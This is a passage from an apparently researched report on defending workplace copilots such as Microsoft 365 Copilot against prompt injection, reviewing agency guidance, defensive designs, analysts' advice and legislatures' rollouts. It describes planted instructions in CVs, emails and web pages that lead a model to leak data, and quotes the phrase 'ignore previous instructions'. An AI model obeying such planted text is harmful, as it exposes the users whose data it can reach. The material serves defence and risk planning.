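The most closely reasoned advice comes from Britain's NCSC. David C, its technical director for platforms research, had noticed that many security professionals assumed prompt injection was much like SQL injection. In his blog post of 8 December 2025, he calls the comparison dangerous, because people who overlook the differences may choose defences that don't work. His argument has five steps:

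1. SQL injection has a complete remedy, which is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately.
2. The remedy works because a database processes commands and data differently.
3. A language model doesn't. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.
4. Current defences, such as detecting injections or marking outside text as data, try to add a distinction that the model itself lacks.
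5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy, so developers should expect some attacks to succeed and limit the damage.

In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model may treat that instruction as part of its task.

In the fifth step, David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection. He tells security teams more firmly that no product or appliance can currently remove the risk completely.

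### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own privileges.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

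Programmers can fix such a deputy by making it use the user's permissions whenever it handles a file the user has named. Copilot already works this way. It can open only what the signed-in employee can open, so a trainee can't use it to read the board's papers.

When the finance director's Copilot reads a stranger's email, the stranger's instructions run with her permissions. The classic fix would require the copilot to distinguish her instructions from the stranger's, which a model can't do reliably. David C therefore calls the model "inherently" confusable.

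He advises developers to judge a design by the most damage an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. By that test, an assistant that can only look up the holiday policy poses little risk. An assistant that can read a finance director's mailbox and send email on her behalf poses a serious one, because an attacker could read her messages and impersonate her.

### Objections to the argument

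The third step is weaker than it seems, because people also have no built-in barrier between instructions and information, yet an experienced office assistant seldom obeys a stranger's letter telling her to send the payroll abroad. Training might eventually make models just as hard to fool. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all the new attacks in the follow-up to the LLMail-Inject contest.

But those attacks were unrefined, and even a low success rate is enough when attackers can easily make many attempts. An email that fools one company's copilot will also probably work on many others that run the same model, whereas a con artist has to fool each human assistant separately.

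Researchers have also designed systems that guarantee some protection even if the model is fooled, and David C recommends two papers on them. The first, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, presented a system called CaMeL in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads outside text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before every action.

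Suppose an employee asks CaMeL to send a contract to the address in a client's email. Instructions planted in that email can't add a step, such as searching for salaries, to the program CaMeL writes from the employee's request. They could still supply the wrong address, so the company also needs a rule about who may receive the contract.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. These figures don't measure the added work for a company, which has to write the security rules and ask employees to approve actions that the rules can't settle.

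In the second paper, also from 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that protect an agent by restricting what it can do. In one, the agent must fix its plan before it reads any outside text. It can then summarise today's emails, but it can't carry out even a reasonable request it finds in one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models.

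These designs support David C's conclusion more than they undermine it, because the guarantees come from software outside the model. But they also show that "never properly fixed" is too pessimistic for narrow tasks. Copilot, however, is useful largely because employees can ask it almost anything, and its customers can't rebuild it to use these designs.

David C also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, and developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of break-ins. The comparison fits companies that build their own agents, since each has to secure its own design. It fits Copilot less well because Microsoft can repair Copilot for every customer at once, whereas thousands of website owners had to fix SQL injection separately. However, one undiscovered flaw in Copilot exposes all its customers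 at the same time.

### What builders and customers can do with the advice

David C writes mainly for builders. The table shows how his advice carries over to a company that has bought a finished copilot.

| Advice | A builder can | A Copilot customer can |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the risk | Train developers in prompt injection | Tell security staff and managers that some risk will remain |
| Limit actions with ordinary software | Block privileged tools when the model handles outside text | Cut permissions, disconnect tools and block external email |
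| Make attacks harder | Mark outside text before the model reads it | Do little, because Microsoft controls this step |
| Monitor | Log the model's full input and output and every tool call | Keep the records Microsoft provides |
| Reject unsuitable uses | Decide not to build the system | Withhold the copilot from some people or tasks |

He puts limiting what the model can do ahead of keeping malicious text away from it. By that reasoning, a Copilot customer would do better to clean up permissions and connect fewer tools than to add another scanner. The external-email block is a partial exception, since it keeps text out but doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

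David C particularly distrusts filters that look for known bad phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, as EchoLeak showed. A buyer should therefore ask what a scanner does besides matching phrases.

His advice on monitoring suits custom agents better than Copilot. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. An outsider targeting a company's custom agent has to practise on that agent and may leave such traces. An attacker targeting Copilot can practise in their own tenant, where the victim will never see the failed attempts.

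David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case" for a language model. He doesn't name workplace copilots or suggest a threshold. A company has to ask whether it could accept the result if a planted email succeeded. A team that answers questions about published policies probably could, but lawyers working on a secret takeover may not be able to, even if the attack is unlikely.

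### ETSI's standard

David C matches his advice to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a technical specification that the European standards body ETSI published in April 2025. ETSI turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. Wired-Gov reports that the British government planned to align its own code of practice with the new standard.

ETSI assigns duties by role in its standard. Developers create or adapt an AI system, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control the permissions on its data. Microsoft is clearly a developer of Copilot. A customer appears to be both a system operator and a data custodian, and is probably also a developer if it builds its own agents.

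Several of the operator's duties apply directly to Copilot:

- give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of granting them
- review the risks when a new setting or option appears
- test the system before deployment, preferably with independent testers
- log what the system and its users do
- prepare and test a plan for security incidents
- tell users about threats that the developer can't resolve

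ETSI also requires the developer to tell operators about threats it can't resolve, and says it should describe the possible impact and recommend actions. Prompt injection is an obvious example, and Microsoft has publicly called it an inherent risk. A customer could use these provisions to ask Microsoft which settings would have limited each published attack, since Microsoft's notices on server-side fixes don't have to cover that.

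Other requirements fit a cloud product less well. Operators must tell users before updating a model, but Microsoft updates Copilot on its own servers, so a customer may not know in time to warn them. Developers and operators must also ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which nobody can promise for prompt injection. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that AI systems still carry a higher level of risk after an organisation applies controls.

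None of the numbered requirements in ETSI's standard mentions prompt injection by name. Its examples of attacks to consider involve corrupting a model's training data or extracting information about it. A company could therefore follow the examples closely and still overlook prompt injection through planted emails, although the general duty to analyse threats should cover it.

ETSI distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Even a "shall" binds an organisation only if it has chosen to meet the standard or must do so under a law or contract.

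### Guidance from other countries

Ireland's cyber security agency, NCSC-IE, addresses deployment more directly in its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written for government departments and other public bodies. The assessment includes EchoLeak as a case study, but NCSC-IE says it is "fully supportive" of AI adoption across the public sector.

The assessment advises organisations to assign responsibilities and set usage rules before deployment, identify their most important assets, and add AI risks to existing security procedures. It warns that loose permissions and uncontrolled document sharing make accidental exposure more likely. A department could use the assessment to decide what needs protecting, then consult NCSC-IE's separate guidelines for specific controls.

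NCSC-IE also surveyed public bodies, but only 12 of the 77 people it invited replied. Half of the respondents' organisations gave only some staff access to cloud-based language models. More than 90% of respondents were concerned about employees using AI tools without approval. With so few replies, these figures do not show what is typical of Irish public bodies.

The assessment separates laws from voluntary frameworks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds any public body that handles personal data. NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive, requires organisations in critical sectors to manage risks and report incidents, though Ireland still had to pass a law to put it into effect. The EU's AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk AI systems. NCSC-IE also recommends CyFun, a voluntary set of general security controls that can help organisations meet their NIS2 duties.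 It expects CyFun certification to become available in Ireland in 2027.

Australia's cyber security agency published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024 with American, British, German and other partners. The guidance predates EchoLeak, but it is written for organisations that use AI systems and lists practical questions for them to consider, such as how they will manage privileged access and whether they can run a trial first. In August 2025 the German and French agencies, BSI and ANSSI, published design principles for language-model systems. These are mainly useful to builders and are based on "zero trust", the idea that a system shouldn't trust any user or component by default.

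The agencies largely agree that organisations should limit permissions, keep logs and expect some risk to remain. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they draw on one another's work. David C matches his advice to ETSI's specification, ETSI cites earlier NCSC guidelines, and NCSC-IE cites both the NCSC guidelines and ETSI's standard. The advice makes sense given how the attacks work, but the agencies don't report tests of how much it reduces data theft from copilots.

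### A data-protection authority on Copilot

Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, examined Copilot in 2024 together with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, which was considering whether to adopt it. Datatilsynet advised organisations to put their access permissions in order first, assess the privacy risks of the tasks they planned to use Copilot for, and introduce it in small steps.

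Datatilsynet's guidance came from a joint project and is not a ruling on whether Copilot is lawful. The agency was concerned with issues such as personal data appearing in answers and employers monitoring their staff. The project predated the first public zero-click attack, but following its advice would also limit what a planted email could reach.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, gave blunter advice about AI browsers, a related product. Analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts told security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future, according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

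According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, Gartner defines an AI browser as one with both a sidebar that can summarise the page a user is viewing and an agent that can navigate websites and complete tasks on them. The agent can also act on sites where the user has logged in. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are examples. Thurrott points out that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, also fits the definition.

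Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the analysts' reasons for blocking AI browsers. A malicious page could give the agent instructions, or a phishing site could trick it into revealing passwords. The agent could also make expensive mistakes without any attacker, such as booking the wrong flights. The browser could send company data to its maker's cloud, and employees might use the agent to complete their security training. Gartner expects it will take years to understand the risks, and that cautious organisations may need to keep the block for longer.

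Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, objected that blanket bans seldom last. He would rather companies assess the AI service behind each browser. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* argues that the danger comes from AI agents and their access to data, whatever program they run in. It says that blocking Comet achieves little if employees can paste the same document into a chatbot, and that a company "cannot ban Microsoft" or Slack.

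The point about agents is right, and ReLeak supports it, since those attacks needed no AI browser. But blocking AI browsers still reduces what an attacker can do, because it removes one agent that can act on every website where an employee has logged in. The claim about Microsoft also treats two decisions as one, because a company can keep Word and Outlook without giving everyone a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

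Security Boulevard instead recommends specialised security products and names six suppliers. One is Protect AI, whose detector did badly in the study by Nasr and colleagues. A company that replaced a block with such a product would exchange a deterministic control for a probabilistic one.

Only paying clients can read Gartner's full reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Gartner has since revised the advice. The press coverage dates from the report's launch, and a company that still relies on the advice should ask Gartner for the current version.

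### What analysts advise on Copilot itself

Gartner was wary of Copilot well before EchoLeak. In *How to Make Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Ready*, Litan wrote that Gartner didn't yet consider Copilot fully ready for enterprises, at least in regulated industries. Gartner's *Go Beyond Baseline Microsoft 365 GenAI Controls to Secure Copilot* (2024) advised companies with sensitive operations to add another supplier's safeguards or consider a different product.

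Its later public advice is more about managing Copilot than avoiding it. Xu, one of the analysts behind the browser report, spoke about Copilot's five main security risks at a Gartner conference in Sydney. daily.dev summarises them:

- Copilot makes overshared documents easier to find.
- Malicious prompts could make it run harmful code.
- Connections to other companies' applications could expose sensitive data.
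- Attackers could use prompt injection.
- Copilot could produce offensive or culturally unacceptable text.

Xu recommended turning on Microsoft's content filters, restricting Copilot's access to email and outside applications, monitoring what users can open, and training users to check Copilot's answers. Restricting access is the most effective of these against a zero-click attack because it can prevent Copilot from reading both the planted message and some of the data. Checking answers helps little, since the attacker may already have the data by the time the employee reads anything.

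Headlines about the talk focused on Xu's suggestion to ban Copilot on Friday afternoons. Windows Central's *Should tired workers be banned from using Microsoft Copilot on Friday afternoons?* makes clear that he was joking. He was concerned that tired employees wouldn't notice offensive text before passing it on, a risk unrelated to planted emails.

The same analyst recommended blocking AI browsers but only restricting Copilot. The two positions are compatible if an AI browser's agent can act on any website, while Copilot's actions are narrower and an administrator can limit them. This difference shrinks as Microsoft adds agents. In June 2026 Gartner advised companies to limit early use of Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for carrying out tasks, before deciding who should have it in the longer term. The public summary of Gartner's *Copilot Cowork’s Consumption Shift Demands New Governance and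 Usage Discipline* (2026) bases this advice on cost and governance, since Microsoft charges for Cowork by use. Limiting use also gives attackers fewer agents to target.

An analyst's audience also matters, because a firm selling Copilot services faces a different question from a customer deciding whether to deploy Copilot at all. *Security and Governance* (Ryan and Roth, 2025), published two months after EchoLeak became public, was written for Microsoft's partners, which sell those services. In it, Gartner urged them to guide customers through their security and governance difficulties or risk missing the business opportunity.

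The paywall affects which advice the public sees. Suppliers have good reason to publicise reports that mention them favourably, and would be less likely to publicise one that advised customers not to buy. Orchestry, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, lists several Gartner reports from May and June 2026 on its website. One of them, on Copilot's usefulness, names Orchestry as an option for customers who need such tools.

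IANS Research offers a checklist, *Securing Microsoft 365 Copilot*, in exchange for readers' contact details. It covers governance, permissions, settings and structured tests of how Copilot behaves. In November 2026, Directions on Microsoft, a firm that analyses Microsoft's products, called the Microsoft 365 features for governing AI "a dog's breakfast" because they are spread across so many of Microsoft's compliance, identity and security tools. An administrator who wants to protect the finance director has to hide sites in SharePoint, write DLP rules in Purview and set a separate policy for web search, and could easily finish one of these jobs and assume the others are done.

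## Bans, pauses and staged rollouts

A company that doubts it can set up all these controls correctly can keep the copilot away from some or all of its employees. It has four ways to do so:

- A **ban** forbids the product, usually blocks it on work devices, and comes with no plan to bring it back.
- A **pause** lasts until a set date or until something specific has changed.
- **Switching off a feature** leaves the product in place without one of its abilities, such as searching the user's mail.
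- A **staged rollout** gives the product to one group at a time, with a check before each new group gets it.

A pause can look like a ban to employees who have lost the product. One way to tell them apart is by what would make the organisation change its mind, which depends on why it acted. It may worry that its data will go to a cloud service it hasn't approved, that the copilot will show employees overshared files, or that an outsider will use prompt injection to steal data.

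| Reason for holding back | What could end the pause | What that leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Data going to the vendor's cloud | A contract and a version of the service that keep data where the organisation wants it | Oversharing and prompt injection |
| Oversharing | A permission clean-up | The cloud contract, and prompt injection aimed at files employees really need |
| Prompt injection | Nothing yet, if the organisation wants a complete fix | – |

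Britain's NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, so a company that waits for a complete fix before allowing copilots may wait indefinitely. It needs a condition it can meet, such as a successful test of the external-email block and an agreed limit on what one employee's copilot can access.

### The US House of Representatives

In June 2023 the US House of Representatives allowed staff limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT and banned the free one. On 29 March 2024, more than 14 months before the first public zero-click attack on Microsoft Copilot, it removed Copilot from all House Windows devices and blocked it. Axios' *Scoop* quotes the guidance, in which Catherine Szpindor, then the House's Chief Administrative Officer, cited "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services".

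The ban covered only the commercial version of Copilot, and for the product as a whole it turned out to be a pause. Szpindor's office told Axios that it would evaluate a version for government users, which Microsoft planned to release later that year. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024) reports that Szpindor told staff about the planned review on 3 April, five days after the removal.

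A December 2024 report by the Committee on House Administration (2024) describes the House's new policy for AI in general, under which officials judge each proposed use by its risk. They could approve some uses quickly and prohibit others, such as making deepfake images of people without permission. The report already lists Copilot among the uses the Chief Administrative Officer had disclosed.

The committee had also noticed that suppliers were adding AI features to software the House had already approved. Staff could therefore start using AI without visiting a chatbot's website or asking anyone, so the committee began to treat purchasing as the main place to track AI. A ban on a named product likewise doesn't cover a similar feature that arrives in an update to other software.

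The House reversed course on 17 September 2025. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, members and staff would get the Copilot chatbot with "heightened legal and data protections". A limited number of staff in each office would also get Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can connect to their email and OneDrive files. The House offered up to 6,000 licences for a year. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) describes the deployment as a pilot that followed more than two years of review.

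The difference between the two products matters for security because only the connected version can search a mailbox and retrieve a planted email. House Speaker Mike Johnson blurred that difference when he announced that 6,000 staff would get "Microsoft Copilot chat". Copilot Chat normally needs no paid licence, so the 6,000 licences were presumably for the connected version.

The new legal and data protections addressed the objection raised in 2024, but they don't prevent prompt injection, and House offices receive a lot of text from strangers. In the first half of 2026, one House platform processed more than 20 million messages from organised email campaigns, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). It is unclear how many of these messages reach mailboxes that Copilot can search.

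### What followed in the House in 2026

By 17 December 2025, 150 Member offices had licences, roughly a third of the total. Representative Stephanie Bice gave that figure at a hearing recorded in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), and said every office would be able to get licences in January. Microsoft's training began in February. In June, after a separate pilot, the House released a secure AI chatbot to all staff. The Chief Administrative Officer's report doesn't name the product.

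By August about half of the 6,000 licences were in use and House officials had extended the deal, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). In theory, an office must have a written AI policy to get Copilot. But most of the staff the newspaper interviewed didn't know the House's rules, and nobody could name a case of the House or Senate disciplining anyone for breaking them.

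One of those rules forbids staff from entering sensitive material, such as constituents' information, into a chatbot. The rule makes sense for a chatbot that receives only what people type. But a copilot connected to a mailbox can retrieve a constituent's letter by itself, so an aide could follow the rule and still get an answer based on the letter. To prevent this, the House would have to limit what Copilot can retrieve.

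### The Senate's chatbot without a mailbox

In March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot Chat, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with official data. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the memo from the office of the Senate's chief information officer. According to the memo, Copilot Chat doesn't search email, internal drives, shared folders or Teams chats, and has no Senate data except what a user shares in a prompt.

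The Senate had in effect approved Copilot with its automatic access to email switched off, and that feature matters most for zero-click attacks. Copilot Chat does not read a stranger's email just because it is in a senator's inbox. An aide could still paste the email into the chat and ask for a summary, but any hidden instructions could reach only what was in that conversation.

The memo justifies the approval by citing Microsoft's government cloud, as well as federal and Senate security requirements. It doesn't mention prompt injection, and the Senate may have left out the mailbox for other reasons, including cost. Leaving it out protects the Senate either way, as long as Microsoft enforces the separation.

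McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices still had no permission to use more advanced AI tools in September. Staff lose a lot without them. Copilot Chat can polish a briefing, but an aide still has to search her own email to find what a department promised last spring.

### The European Parliament

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on official devices, including writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and web-page summaries, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Email and calendar applications kept working. The Parliament wouldn't identify the manufacturers or operating systems, so it is unclear whether any of the features belonged to Microsoft's Copilot. The Next Web says the decision covered only tablets and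 phones, while Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* includes laptops.

The Parliament's support desk told staff that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could do itself. The desk was still working out how much data the providers received, and considered it safer to keep the features off until it knew. The House had given the same reason in 2024, and the Parliament applied it to individual features.

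The Parliament can switch off features only on devices it owns, so it also advised members to check the AI settings on their personal phones and tablets and not to expose work emails to tools that scan content.

Officials said the measure was temporary and would last until the IT department had finished its assessment. Neither report gives a date for that, so the February coverage doesn't show whether the features are still off in December 2026.

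### Surveys of pilots and delays

Surveys cover many more organisations than these three legislatures, but they are harder to interpret. Gartner's 2024 survey found that 60% of respondents were running Copilot pilots, and only 6% had finished one and were moving to a large-scale deployment. *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Goss, Cain and Roth, 2024) also reports that oversharing and security concerns were significantly affecting deployments. Gartner's public summary of August 2024 doesn't give the number of respondents.

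Gartner presented its next survey in Sydney in May 2025, a month before EchoLeak became public. Of 187 IT leaders, 40% said their organisations were piloting Copilot and another 19% were planning to. Of the organisations that had finished a pilot, 5% were moving to a larger deployment that year, according to techpartner.news. The 5% leaves out organisations that hadn't finished a pilot, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 6%.

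Security was only part of the reason organisations held back on Copilot in 2025. A Gartner analyst said most were waiting to see where it made sense, and a return on its cost was hard to show. Reducing the risks also took much more effort than most had planned. Their problems included oversharing, data loss and too much disorganised content.

CoreView surveyed 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers at organisations using Microsoft 365. In *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (21 July 2026), it reports that 66% had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment because they feared it could expose confidential SharePoint data. The figure was 73% among senior executives and 60% among managers.

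CoreView sells a product for finding and fixing this problem, and its chief executive recommends the product in the press release. Even with a random sample, the 66% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. CoreView doesn't explain in the release how it chose its respondents, 86% of whom were in the United States.

The figure also combines short delays, such as two weeks to fix one HR site, with outright cancellations. An organisation can also delay Copilot in its legal department while using it in marketing, so CoreView's result is compatible with Copilot's wide use among large companies.

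Some coverage made the result sound stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that 73% of the organisations that delayed or cancelled did so because AI might surface confidential information. In CoreView's release, 73% is the share of respondents concerned that AI is already doing this, and the release doesn't present it as a reason for delay.

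CoreView found that 63% of organisations postpone or limit reviews of who can open what, because the reviews take too long. If a company pauses Copilot until it has cleaned up its permissions but keeps postponing the clean-up, Copilot stays off indefinitely even though nobody decided to ban it.

### Did zero-click attacks change anyone's decision?

If a disclosure had changed an organisation's decision, the organisation would probably have cited it, or at least become more cautious soon afterwards. The legislatures' decisions don't fit that pattern well.

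| Decision | Type | Stated reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, March 2024 | Ban on one version, then a pause | Data going to unapproved clouds | 14 months before EchoLeak |
| House, September 2025 | Staged rollout | Modernisation, with better data protection | 3 months after EchoLeak |
| European Parliament, February 2026 | Features switched off | Unclear what data providers received | 8 months after EchoLeak |
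| Senate, March 2026 | Chatbot without mailbox access | Met federal and Senate security requirements | 9 months after EchoLeak |

The House is the clearest case. Its technical staff began testing Copilot in June 2025, the same month Aim Labs published the EchoLeak attack, and the House expanded access three months later. Axios and FedScoop don't mention the attack in their reports on the expansion. House officials may have decided that Microsoft's fix was enough, or restricted Copilot in ways they didn't announce.

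CoreView's survey can't settle the question either. Its main result concerns confidential SharePoint data, and Gartner's respondents already had similar worries in 2024. The results also don't distinguish people who took oversharing more seriously after reading about EchoLeak from people who had never heard of it.

Gartner lists prompt injection among its reasons for telling companies to block AI browsers, but that is an analyst's advice about a different product. The zero-click disclosures probably reinforced older worries more than they changed decisions, though the evidence is thin because companies rarely explain such decisions in public. A bank that cancelled Copilot after EchoLeak would have little reason to announce it.

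There is also a good argument against pausing because of a particular disclosure. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak and ReLeak before they were published, so switching Copilot off on publication day could help only against flaws that were still unpublished. A disclosure should therefore affect a company's estimate of how often such flaws turn up, and that estimate should matter just as much in months without disclosures.

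### Choosing who goes first

A staged rollout lets a company learn from a small group before it exposes everyone. The House started with technical staff in June 2025, moved to early adopters and leadership staff in September, and reached 150 Member offices by December.

Technical staff are a sensible first group because they are likely to notice odd behaviour. But some of them may hold administrator accounts, which are among the most valuable to an attacker, so they should test the copilot from ordinary accounts. Senior leaders are a riskier choice for an early stage because their mailboxes are likely to be among the most sensitive in the organisation, even though they may be influential and keen to try the product.

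Gartner's analyst said that some organisations limited Copilot to "low-risk, trusted users". Limiting it to trusted users doesn't protect against a planted email, because the victim doesn't have to do anything wrong. Choosing low-risk users does help, since the risk depends on how much sensitive material a user's copilot can reach and how much outside mail it reads.

A good first group might be an internal training team, because it has plenty of documents to search, gets little mail from strangers, and holds files that would be of little value to a thief. However, the company would learn little from this group about how Copilot will behave in a sales department full of customers' emails.

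### What must be true before the next group

The company should write down its conditions before the pilot starts, when nobody has grown attached to the product yet. For each new group, an administrator could check that:

- somebody has reviewed what each member can open, starting with the people who can open the most
- Copilot can't find harmless test emails from outside, if the external-email block covers the group
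- Copilot refuses to use a labelled test file in every application the group will have
- the test questions appear in the audit log
- somebody has practised withdrawing access and knows how long it takes

According to a Microsoft notice to administrators, a "Readiness" view in the admin centre compares a tenant with Microsoft's recommended settings. It changes nothing automatically and doesn't require a Copilot licence, so a company can check the results before buying one. *Latest enhancements for Copilot security, management, and analytics* (Ke, 2026) announced an expanded Microsoft deployment guide that includes the company's advice on oversharing. Both reflect Microsoft's view of what is ready, and Microsoft wants to sell licences.

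"No incidents during the pilot" is almost worthless as a condition for expanding a rollout. Suppose a full rollout would lead to 0.4 thefts a year, as in the invented example used earlier for the exposure formula. If every employee faced the same risk, a 90-day pilot with 25 of 500 employees would have about a 99.5% chance of passing without a theft. Even with all 500 employees, the chance would be about 91%. The pilot would also pass if a theft occurred but the company didn't notice it.

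### Withdrawing access

A company can withdraw the connected copilot by removing an employee's licence, and can keep Copilot Chat available as a fallback. As in the Senate, the employee would still have help with writing, but the assistant could no longer search her mail and files. Removing the licence doesn't delete documents the copilot has already created, so any confidential material in them stays wherever she saved them.

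The company should also decide in advance what would trigger a withdrawal. During the label fault of January 2026, for example, a finance department that relied on labels to protect its emails could have lost access to Copilot as soon as a labelled test message appeared in an answer, and regained it once the test passed again. For some customers, that would have meant at least 20 days without Copilot.

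Employees won't welcome losing Copilot. In Gartner's 2024 survey, respondents reported that 90% of employees would fight to keep it, although 72% struggled to fit it into their daily work. A fixed licence term makes withdrawal easier because somebody has to decide whether to renew. The House bought its licences for a year, but extended them with only about half in use. Removing unused licences is the least disruptive way to reduce exposure, though it mainly guards against future use.

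### How much a pilot reduces exposure

A small pilot isn't necessarily low-risk. In the hypothetical company of 500 used earlier for the external-email block, a theft can do 100 units of harm through each of ten executives, 80 through each of 15 assistants, finance managers and IT administrators, and 20 through each of the 475 ordinary employees. The last column assumes that attackers choose whom to email at random from all 500 people and that every copilot is equally easy to fool.

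| Who has the copilot | Share of employees | Most harm from one attack | Expected harm per random email, compared with a full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten executives | 2% | 100 | 9% |
| 25 ordinary employees | 5% | 20 | 4% |
| All 475 ordinary employees | 95% | 20 | 81% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100 | 100% |

The executive pilot covers only 2% of the company, but an attacker who knows whom to target can do as much harm as they could after a full rollout. A pilot with 25 ordinary employees has more than twice as many users, but its worst case is a fifth as harmful. The company could give the copilot to 95% of its employees without increasing that worst case, although it would become much more vulnerable to mass attacks.

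Many pilots probably start with executives anyway, since they approve the budget and want to see what they are paying for. Some may agree to wait if they are told they are too valuable to go first. Otherwise, the company could give them Copilot Chat first, or wait to connect the copilot to their files until the company has flagged the most sensitive sites and blocked outside mail.

### The case for a ban

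A ban is the most reliable control against planted emails, because a copilot that nobody has can't retrieve one, even if researchers later find new flaws. The company doesn't have to label files, test Microsoft's rules or trust a code sandbox, and an administrator can check the ban by trying to open the product. A small team working on a secret takeover may lose little by going without a copilot for a few months.

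The usual objection to bans is that employees will turn to unapproved tools. The Washington Post found plenty of loosely controlled AI use in Congress. A former senior House staffer described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as "a free-for-all". Another aide put years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. House administrators could not limit the data available to that account or see a log of its activity.

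Both chambers had already approved several chatbots, so these examples don't show that bans cause unapproved use. Approving some tools didn't prevent it either. One reason may be that the approved tools can't do some of the work staff want done. The House's version of Copilot, for example, refuses to criticise parties or politicians, and such criticism is a large part of some press aides' work.

Confusion is another likely cause. Wilson (2026) of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that staff at every training session she gave were unsure what the House permitted. She also said that security reviews of new tools often took more than a year, and argued that such delays don't make the House more secure. That goes too far, since a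 tool can't leak House data while staff aren't using it. But her proposal to review low-risk tools faster is sound, because it would leave reviewers more time for tools that read mailboxes.

There is also some evidence that people follow restrictions. A Republican press secretary whose office has strict limits told the newspaper that her team could "churn out so many op-eds" if it used AI more freely. She considered the limits unfair, which suggests that her office mostly observed them, but she had also caught her own press assistant breaking them. All of this is anecdotal, and none of it shows how many additional employees start using unapproved tools because of a ban, which a company would need to know.

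That number matters because the two risks differ in size. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot exposes that contract. A successful attack on her copilot can reach everything she can open, but it should happen far less often. Suppose a ban prevents 40 units of expected harm a year, and each additional employee who turns to unapproved tools causes half a unit. The ban does more harm than good if it leads more than 80 additional employees to use those tools. If 100 employees use them after the ban but 40 already did before, the ban added 60 users, who cause 30 units of harm, and the company is still 10 units better off.

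A ban prevents less harm if the company already has good controls. If labels and the email block have reduced the copilot's expected harm to 14 units, a ban can't prevent more than that, and 28 additional employees are enough to cancel the benefit. A ban therefore makes most sense for a company that hasn't cleaned up its permissions yet, or for a few people whose files would do exceptional damage if leaked. A manager can ask each of those few people what they are using instead.

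## Who carries the remaining risk, the vendor or the customer

A company that has cleaned up its permissions, labelled its files and blocked outside email still faces some chance of a theft. Residual risk is the exposure that remains after the company's chosen controls are in place. In the earlier invented example for the exposure formula, it was 14 units a year with labels and the email block on, if half the blocked attempts moved to documents.

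Three questions about the remaining risk are easy to confuse: who can reduce it, who is legally answerable for a theft, and who ends up paying. For example, only Microsoft could repair the image flaw in ReLeak. But if a thief had used the flaw to take a hospital's patient records, the hospital would have had to deal with the regulator and would probably have paid most of the costs.

### What each side controls

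Microsoft controls Copilot's model, filters, image display, fixes and defaults. The customer controls permissions, labels, optional blocks and who gets Copilot. Neither can do the other's part, since a customer can't patch the code sandbox and Microsoft can't know that only 30 people should be able to open a particular HR site.

Microsoft divides the work in much the same way in its "AI Shared Responsibility Model". In a planning guide for public bodies and other regulated organisations, Microsoft makes the customer solely responsible for training users, setting a usage policy and applying administrative controls. Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for access management, data governance, agents and connections to outside data. In these shared areas, the customer chooses the settings and Microsoft "enforces the customer configured controls".

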